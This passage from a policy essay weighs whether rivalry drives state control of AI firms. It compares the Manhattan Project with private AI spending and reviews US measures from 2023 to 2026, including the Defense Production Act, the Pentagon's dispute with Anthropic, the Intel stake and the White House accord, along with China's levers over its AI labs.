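
The four firms are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tom's Hardware reported the total after the firms' first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The reported total is almost six times the Manhattan Project's equivalent. Some of the money is not for AI, and some pays for sites outside the United States. But the part spent on AI in the United States would fall short of the Manhattan Project's equivalent only if it were below about 17 per cent of the total.

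The comparison still overstates what the companies spend on developing frontier models. Most of their capital spending goes on buildings and equipment that will serve ordinary customers for years, whereas the Manhattan Project's budget paid for work towards a single goal. The four firms also compete with one another, so they duplicate a lot of work that a single project might avoid.

Even so, the figures weaken the argument from cost. According to the base-rate study, governments are likely to control more of the expensive technologies because few other organisations can afford them. That was true of uranium enrichment in 1942, and it helps to explain why the state owned the wartime rubber plants, but private companies can afford AI. Companies were already spending more than the government in 2017, when, by Leung's figures, Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development of all kinds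 and Alphabet spent $13.9 billion. The US budget for 2019 allotted $5.3 billion to autonomous and unmanned systems.

The US government could afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would cost $124 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of federal spending of roughly $7 trillion. Matching what the four companies spend would take about a tenth of the federal total. A state project that tried to overtake them by building everything itself would therefore need an extraordinary budget and would still have to wait for chips and electricity.

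Using machines that already exist would be quicker, and companies own most of them. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in a sample of 500 AI supercomputers rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The private share may well be higher now, given how much companies have spent since.

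Officials could rent computing capacity from companies, but they might have to compete with other customers for it. The US government often used compulsion in such cases during the Second World War, so an urgent state project might force companies to give it priority in their data centres, even if it left lab ownership unchanged.

### Civilian use and the value of wide adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding gives a reason why a government facing a rival might avoid concentrating AI in one project. He argues that in past industrial revolutions, dominating a new, fast-growing industry and keeping most of its profits did less to change the balance of power than spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy faster than rivals did. Spreading the technology this way makes a country more productive in many industries at once.

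He supports this with three cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain gained from the wide use of machinery across its industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised production. In the late twentieth century, Japan took a large share of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding's explanation for why it did not is that the United States used computers in a wider range of industries.

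The spread of a new technology takes time and depends on many competent engineers, not only a few brilliant inventors. American factories did not get half their power from electric motors until around 1920, almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York. If AI spreads in a similar way, a country that invents the best model but restricts its use could fall behind one that adopts slightly weaker models everywhere. Officials who accept this would respond to rivalry by paying for training and encouraging businesses to use AI, rather than by moving the labs into a secret programme.

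Ding's argument may not apply to AI. His cases concern economic power over decades, but a weapon or a cyber capability could affect a war within months. AI might also speed up AI research, letting an early leader extend its lead before slower forms of adoption had much effect. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample, and the countries involved differed in many other ways.

The state could also control development without preventing wide use. A government that owned the best models could sell access to them through an API, much as a public utility sells electricity, and keep only the most dangerous capabilities secret. Ding's argument is therefore stronger against secrecy and restrictions on use than against state ownership. His argument also concerns what would serve a country best, and a government that believes it is in a short race to a decisive weapon may act on that belief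 even if Ding is right.

### People, copying and the finishing line

Scientific work accounted for only about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, but top scientists were one of its scarcest resources. Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part across the country. He distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few exceptional people can make, from "grind", the progress a government can get with enough money and labour. The Army could hire more builders for Oak Ridge, but no country could quickly have found many more elite physicists. Many of the elite physicists already worked at American universities, and others had fled to the United States to escape Hitler's persecution.

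A state AI project would need the same kind of people, and they have more choice than the physicists did. Several companies compete for them, and those who dislike their employer can start their own company, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. A government that bought OpenAI could lose many of the people who made it valuable, as Britain lost sixteen of Power Jets' engineers after it nationalised the company. Many leading researchers in the United States also come from abroad, including China, and might fail or refuse the security checks that a secret project would require.

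Because these researchers can leave, a government might bargain with them or restrict their movements. The rivalry hypothesis predicts restriction if bargaining fails. But a law that stopped researchers from changing jobs could not make them have good ideas, and it might deter others from entering the field. Coercion is likely to be more effective for controlling data centres than for getting useful work from researchers.

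AI is also easier to steal than the atomic bomb was. Despite its spies and a detailed official American report on the bomb programme, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, because it first had to build reactors and processing plants. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. A rival could even get useful information by buying access to a model and training another on its answers.

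Officials cannot recall a model once it has been copied, so they have a reason to take control of secrecy and release before a valuable model exists. They do not have the same reason to direct research or own the company. In the bomb programme, knowledge was in some respects easier to protect than the scientists expected. American researchers published their discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, in 1940. According to Ord, Soviet scientists made use of the article only three years later, after espionage had alerted them to the importance of plutonium. AI developers can't count on their rivals to overlook what they publish, because those rivals study each new release closely.

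The bomb and Apollo also had clear finishing points. Groves could set a timetable by working backwards from a usable weapon, and everyone could tell whether the United States had landed on the Moon. Nobody has an equivalent test for AI. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a system must score well on tests of general knowledge and programming, assemble a model Ferrari when given suitable equipment, and pass a two-hour test in which human judges ask difficult questions and try to expose it as a computer. A system that could not assemble the model could still transform intelligence work or cyber warfare.

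A government cannot easily say when a state project has done its job if the project has no finishing point. Congress could cut Apollo's budget as the Moon programme's needs declined. The leaders of an AI project could always claim that the next model would be the one that mattered, and officials could keep emergency powers for as long as they thought the rival might build it first. The last premise of the rivalry hypothesis is that governments give powers back when the rivalry eases. An open-ended race makes this premise less likely to hold for AI than for a technology with a clear goal.

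### What makes control easier than before

Few firms train frontier models, which would help a government that wanted control, because officials could reach most of the leading developers with a handful of orders or agreements. The wartime OSRD, by contrast, managed contracts with 461 organisations. However, the number of firms could grow, and companies that publish their models' weights let many others build on their work.

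Large data centres are also difficult to hide. In March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer in Pilz and colleagues' sample, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, roughly as much as 250,000 households. Such a site needs power lines, cooling equipment and usually planning permission, which leave public records, and satellites can photograph the buildings. Officials would still need inspectors or reports from the operator to distinguish a training run from ordinary customers' work.

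Officials could also control AI through the supply of chips, a bottleneck with no equivalent in cryptography. Besides TSMC's factories, the supply depends on Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest details. Many foreign suppliers use American technology, which gives the US government some influence over what they sell and to whom.

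Uranium shows how such a bottleneck can weaken. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Ord notes that this could not last, because low-grade ore was plentiful and other countries could eventually use it. Control of chips can weaken too, because a rival can build its own industry, smuggle in restricted products, rent computers abroad or find ways to achieve more with fewer chips.

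Training methods are improving quickly. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen. At their central estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched three years later with about 4.4 × 10^24, less than a twentieth as many. A government that controls the biggest clusters can keep some control over whoever is in the lead, because the leaders will use the new methods too and still want more compute. It is much less likely to keep any particular capability from a rival for long.

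## State control of AI firms in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 the US government made AI companies report on their models, dropped the requirement, punished one lab for limiting military use, bought a large stake in a chipmaker and signed a voluntary accord with leading AI firms. It did not take over a frontier lab. In several of these episodes, the government relied on the Defense Production Act or threatened to use it.

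### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, with seven titles. It let four of them lapse in 1953, including the president's power to requisition property and the controls on wages and prices. The Act therefore no longer gives the president a general power to take over a company. Three titles remain:

| Title | What it lets the government do | Possible use in AI |
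|---|---|---|
| I | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Put military work ahead of other customers' in a data centre |
| III | Expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy | Pay for chip factories or power supply |
| VII | Collect information from industry; protect firms from antitrust suits when they cooperate under approved agreements; review foreign takeovers | Require reports on models; let labs agree on safety measures |

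Title I is the most coercive part of the Defense Production Act. Someone who wilfully disobeys an order under it risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. But Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to make an engineer work for the government. Commerce Department rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who does not accept its usual terms of sale.

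Congress must periodically renew most of the Defense Production Act, but the provisions on voluntary agreements and foreign takeovers are permanent. A 2018 law extended the temporary parts to September 2025, and the administration was still using the Act's funding a year later. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration planned to spend the money on increasing fuel refining and lowering prices. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June the administration had used the provision on voluntary agreements to address munitions production bottlenecks exposed by the war with Iran.

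In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a wartime law into a general economic tool. If Grabow is right, a president's use of the Act is weak evidence that the president is responding to a foreign rival.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to obtain information from AI developers. Developers of powerful models had to notify the government of large training runs and share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump argued that Biden's AI policies were holding back American innovation.

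The revocation counts against the rivalry hypothesis, because the government gave up a power while the rivalry with China was as intense as before. Trump also argued that less control would help American companies stay ahead of their competitors.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two red lines

In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its AI model, Claude, and permit "all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two "red lines", against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. Both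 limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

The two sides exchanged drafts from December. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

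Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company on 3 March. The next day his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

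Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and doing so might not have worked. His department already had Claude but wanted a contract without the two limits. Anthropic could have argued that those limits were part of its usual terms of sale. Removing restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model would have been harder still. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines a company replying that the government cannot compel it to supply a product that does not exist. He adds that a model obtained by compulsion would fall behind the frontier within about three months, so officials would have to return for the next one. His scenario is speculative, but a research lab does differ in these ways from a factory making a standard product.

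### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | Subverting a system | Manipulating a product |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
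| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | In force; request for rehearing pending |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that § 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct and gave Hegseth no power to order a boycott by all defence contractors. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military was using it. Michael's friendly email and the government's continuing interest in Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, made it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage.

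Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the ruling gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. That is a reason to change suppliers, and Lin had accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but it does not justify ordering defence contractors to stop all other business with the company.

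The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (The National Law Review) reports that the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude's design when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but held that the law was concerned with what a supplier did, regardless of its motive.

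The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

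The surviving designation covers less than Hegseth's original announcement. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but Huamani notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Even so, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the "government only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

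The appeals ruling may matter most for other companies. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the court's reading of "manipulate" could cover any of them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. Unless a higher court or Congress narrows the court's reading, later officials will be able to use the law this way even if relations with China improve.

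The order of events fits the third premise of the rivalry hypothesis. The government negotiated for months, Anthropic refused, and the government then used threats and penalties. The ban on unrelated business with contractors was coercive because it punished Anthropic outside the deal in dispute. Anthropic kept its red lines despite the pressure, and the department turned to other suppliers.

The episode is much weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause. Neither Trump's nor Hegseth's announcement on 27 February mentioned China. Both men objected to a private company limiting what the armed forces could do, an objection they could have made whoever the enemy was.

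### The restriction on Fable 5

In June 2026, the government temporarily restricted Fable 5, a publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Cairo Review reports that officials gave no evidence or details of the suspected *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions.

The Cairo Review names no law as the basis for the restriction. Its account suggests that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision together. The episode did not settle who has authority to delay or restrict a model that its developer considers ready.

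Coercion is hard to score without knowing whether officials relied on a legal order or only made a request. If they relied on an order, Anthropic had to obey it or challenge it in court. If they only made a request, the company may still have complied because it had seen what happened after it refused the Pentagon in February. Centralisation is easier to judge because officials made a release decision that Anthropic would normally have made.

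The stated reason was safety. The Cairo Review says officials may have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos's capabilities, but that this was probably not the main cause.

### Voluntary access before release

The June order set up the voluntary channel for early access. Officials had withdrawn an earlier version in late May, which Lichtenberg describes as reportedly stronger, though The Cairo Review calls the changes slight. The final order provides for classified tests of models' capabilities and promises to keep the companies' information confidential.

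Labs had already been working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models with their developers' consent. In spring 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the arrangement, then quickly removed the web page. The Cairo Review interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government about how to respond to Mythos.

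The government's formal powers over AI companies are weaker than in 2023, when companies had to report to it. But officials can now test models themselves instead of relying on what developers tell them, so the voluntary arrangement may give them better information than compulsory reporting did. The arrangement depends on developers continuing to cooperate, and those with something to hide have the most reason to withdraw.

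The order was mainly a response to security risks from powerful models, but Lichtenberg also links it to discontent among Trump's supporters over lost jobs and the power of technology companies.

### Government shareholdings

In August 2025 the government acquired 433 million shares in Intel for $8.9 billion, or about $20.50 each. The 9.9 per cent stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Much of the price came from grants the government already owed Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking.

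The government's stake in Intel gave it few formal powers. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most matters. The government also received an option to buy more shares if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories, which discourages the company from selling them.

Intel agreed to the share deal under pressure. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his past business ties to Chinese companies. Trump dropped the demand after meeting him. This sequence suggests that Intel may have had reasons beyond money for accepting, but it does not prove that anyone made the shares a condition of Tan keeping his job.

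Klaassen, using Cato Institute figures, counts federal holdings in 40 companies by November 2026. In June, Lichtenberg cited a Cato estimate of about 20. If the counts use the same method, the number roughly doubled in under six months. The counts combine ordinary shares, options to buy shares, and "golden" shares, which can carry special voting rights, so they are a poor measure of how much control officials have.

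Klaassen describes the government's shareholdings as bids for control without an exit strategy, unlike the rescues of earlier crises. Without an exit strategy, the government would have no plan for returning the shares when the rivalry eased, which matters for the rivalry hypothesis. The terms of the Intel deal do not support the claim about control, since the government agreed to vote with the board.

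By June 2026 politicians and executives were discussing stakes in the AI labs themselves. Trump said it would be "a beautiful thing" to make the public a partner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials and, in April, publicly proposed a national wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI firms, payable in shares that would entitle the public to board seats, votes and dividends.

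Altman proposed that companies offer a stake voluntarily, while Sanders would compel them to give one up. Both justified public ownership mainly as a way to share the gains from AI. A stake could also help companies that are losing money. Lichtenberg cites reporting that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposed public ownership. He argued that beating China would be no victory if the United States ended up with similar controls over its own people.

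### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on how they would supervise their own AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposed no new legal duty.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body separate from the Justice Department's task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the force's leaders as Clayton and Michael, along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

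The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on cyber, biological and control risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Michael will build a system for labs to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate delays in reporting but did not specify a penalty.

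On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) gives the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for internal controls. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

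The companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, so the accord does little to centralise decisions. Coercion could increase later. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo behind its designation, will now help decide what happens when a lab reports late. Anthropic may reasonably take his warning more seriously than its wording alone would justify.

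The accord was mainly about safety. Trump also said the Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World", which suggests he had other countries in mind.

### The alleged plan to pressure Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports about his private life. Nvidia was also investigating a foreign intelligence effort that had targeted him. The board first said it did not plan to bring him back, then voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him.

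The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to put pressure on the board. Its account, as retold by Attack of the Fanboy, relies on three anonymous sources. One said the government could make Nvidia move more production to military projects, which might have reduced its profits. An anonymous Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened" and that neither man had proposed this.

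Even if the report is accurate, it does not show that officials threatened Nvidia. It was unclear whether the idea of using wartime law reached the company or the president, and someone familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the discussions as a threat. The evidence of pressure from the White House is stronger. Trump said he had personally persuaded the board, and Nvidia acknowledged receiving advice from senior officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

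The Act does not let the president appoint a chief executive. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute told the Post that the Act's text also did not support tying up Nvidia with military orders for this purpose, and that export controls would be a stronger threat. Nvidia needs government permission for some of its foreign sales, so officials could hurt the company without using the Act.

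According to people involved, Pentagon leaders wanted Huang back because they considered him important to national security, while Trump and Vice President JD Vance thought he could calm the financial markets. A fall in the stock market would have worried a president even without a foreign rival.

### Stages of escalation

The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in three stages, with outright nationalisation as a last resort:

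1. *Visibility:* officials require reports, model tests, security measures and disclosure of computing clusters.
2. *Conditional permission:* the government has a say over large training runs, risky deployments, who may use a model, and the release of weights.
3. *Operational integration:* labs develop models in classified facilities, the armed forces depend on them, and officials direct some of the computing capacity.

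Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. According to The Cairo Review, nationalisation would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. The journal therefore expects the labs to become like defence contractors, privately owned but with security clearances and obligations to the state. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", which the journal interprets as contingency planning.

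Events have not followed the stages in order. Defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude in 2024, an early form of the third stage, and the 2023 reporting rule ended in January 2025. In 2026 Hegseth threatened compulsion before the new channel for early access existed. The stages are more useful as a list of measures than as a timetable, especially since The Cairo Review predicts that officials will improvise during crises.

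The Cairo Review essay describes four triggers that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond, and two had at least partly occurred by the end of 2026. The essay treats Mythos as an early case of a model crossing a danger threshold. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude, which suggests that the armed forces already depended on AI models to some extent. The Force's planned reporting system would reduce the chance that officials learn of a major development too late. None of the measures described here followed a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

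### Scores and stated reasons

The scores below are rough judgements and apply only to the decisions each measure affected.

| Measure | State ownership | Centralisation | Coercion | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting rule | None | Low | Medium | Safety and security |
| February 2026 ban on business with Anthropic | None | Medium | High | Military access |
| Surviving designation of Anthropic | None | Low | Medium | Military access |
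| Fable 5 restriction | None | High | Unclear | Safety |
| June order on early access | None | Low | Low | Safety and security |
| Intel stake | Low | Low | Medium | Return for taxpayers; domestic chipmaking |
| Proposed stakes in AI labs | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low for Altman, high for Sanders | Public revenue |
| September accord and the Force | None | Low | Low so far | Safety; American leadership |
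| Alleged plan for Nvidia | None | Low | High, if officials had carried it out | National security; financial markets |

Officials rarely gave competition with China as their main reason for intervening. This motive was clearest in the Intel deal, because the CHIPS Act was partly a response to China, and in Trump's aims for the Super Intelligence Force. The two most forceful interventions, against Anthropic and Fable 5, were about military access and safety.

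However, stated reasons can omit the most important motives. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" military, and fear of China may be part of why he would not accept a supplier's limits. The United States was also fighting Iran for much of the dispute, and in April the appeals court treated the fighting as a reason for caution. The effect of long-term rivalry therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the war in the Anthropic case.

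Rivalry has also been a reason to limit state control. Trump dropped the 2023 reporting rule, citing American leadership, and Sacks opposed public ownership by comparing it to Chinese practice. The Cairo Review adds a commercial reason for restraint. Customers who fear sudden US restrictions on an American model have more reason to choose an openly published Chinese one, which Washington cannot switch off.

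## State control of AI firms in China

The Chinese state does not own most of the country's leading AI labs, but it can put more pressure on them than the US government can put on American labs. It can withhold approval for a lab's chatbot, stop a foreign company from buying the lab, and bar its founder from travelling.

### What each instrument lets officials decide

| Instrument | What officials can do | Decisions affected |
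|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Withhold approval from services offered to the Chinese public | Release |
| Data and security reviews | Block takeovers, punish data breaches, delay foreign listings | Capital, secrecy |
| Party organisations | Learn managers' plans and press the party's view | None formally in private firms |
| Minority shares with special rights | Appoint a director or veto some decisions | Mostly what a platform publishes |
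| State investment funds | Choose whom to finance, and on what terms | Capital, sometimes research direction |
| Procurement | Choose which models and chips public bodies use | Use, inputs |
| State-built computing capacity | Set prices and priorities for access | Inputs |

Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for AI services that could influence public opinion. Officials check, among other things, whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they control release more than research.

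Reviews can do much more damage to a firm. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed its shares in New York, the cyberspace regulator began investigating how the company handled data. The regulator soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app, and the company left the New York exchange the following year.

Chinese law requires companies to support party organisations on their premises. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before managers take them. It has no such formal right in a private firm, where its influence depends on who its members are and what managers expect to happen if they ignore it.

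State bodies have also taken stakes of about 1 per cent in some internet companies. Stakes this small are useful only for the rights attached to them. In 2021 a state body bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors.

State enterprises can support a lab by using its products. In February 2025 the three big state telecom companies added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services, according to Shanghai Daily's *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse*. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that oversees central state enterprises has pushed them to invest more in computing capacity.

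### The plans: mobilisation, adoption and compute

Chinese leaders call their approach to strategic technology the "new whole-nation system". Under the old system, which produced China's bombs, missiles and first satellite, the state assigned tasks to ministries. A party reform commission endorsed the new system in September 2022 and described it as combining government, market and society. The state sets the goals and pools resources, and firms compete to do much of the work.

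The party applies the idea to AI too, but emphasises using the technology. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes a policy of using the "national system to mobilize resources" while pursuing self-reliance and giving priority to applications. In its October 2025 recommendations for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, the party promised "extraordinary measures" for a list of technologies that included chips, machine tools and basic software, but not AI models. This suggests that leaders thought mobilisation was most needed for supplies that foreign governments could cut off.

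AI Plus, a policy the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Particle News' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan*, a news summary, describes the goal as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, but the 2025 document sets the 90 per cent target only for the use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The policy resembles the wide adoption that Jeffrey Ding recommends.

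The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers the years to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to AI News, the plan calls for "intelligent computing clusters", leasing to give more users access to them, and new ways for government bodies to buy computing services. The Cairo Review reports that it also includes national monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity. Officials who run such a system could send scarce capacity to favoured projects without owning any lab. How much power it gives them depends on whether private data centres have to join.

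### Stakes, travel limits and a blocked takeover

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Its first round closed in early June and raised $7 billion from backers including the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026*. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round himself and kept control of the company, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (18 June 2026).

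A second round brought in more state money. On 24 November etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) named the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. It cited market reports that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 607.8 billion. On those figures, DeepSeek sold a stake of about 17 per cent, part of it to private firms. The investors hold their shares through a single partnership, so their influence depends partly on who controls the partnership's votes.

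Limits on travel have tightened in steps:

- *March 2025:* officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.
- *May 2026:* some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* points out that the state had long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but seldom people in private companies.
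- *15 September 2026:* new State Council rules allowed exit bans on people who break technology-export regulations, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).
- *28 September 2026:* Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, as relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

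Only the State Council rules have been published. Reports of the other measures rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover. The limits make it harder to leave, but they do not force anyone to do research. The Straits Times notes that engineers with global ambitions may respond by moving abroad earlier in their careers.

The government also ordered the reversal of a completed takeover, even though the target had moved its head office to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, for more than $2 billion. Officials opened an inquiry in January and reportedly barred two founders from leaving China in March. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the state planning commission prohibited the deal on 27 April 2026 without explaining why. Manus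 announced on 11 August that it would become independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In April officials were reportedly telling ByteDance and the AI labs Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American investment unless they had approval, according to Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any of three thresholds: 10^26 operations in training, 2 trillion *parameters* (the numbers that make up its weights), or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that four Chinese models exceeded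 the parameter threshold but that none released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold, which is the same one used in President Biden's 2023 order.

The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the legal category for data most important to national security. Exporting models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would usually require a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) points out that these rules could apply even if the data never left China.

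Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The list was still a draft on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but firms have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. A state-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so.

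### Nationalised in all but name, or steered?

Some American analysts regard China's private labs as already nationalised in all but legal title. The travel limits and the Manus case support this view, since a founder who cannot sell his company abroad or leave the country without permission has lost two of a private owner's most important freedoms. Firms rarely refuse the government openly, but this does not mean that they cooperate freely. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them, which probably made other executives more wary of defying the state.

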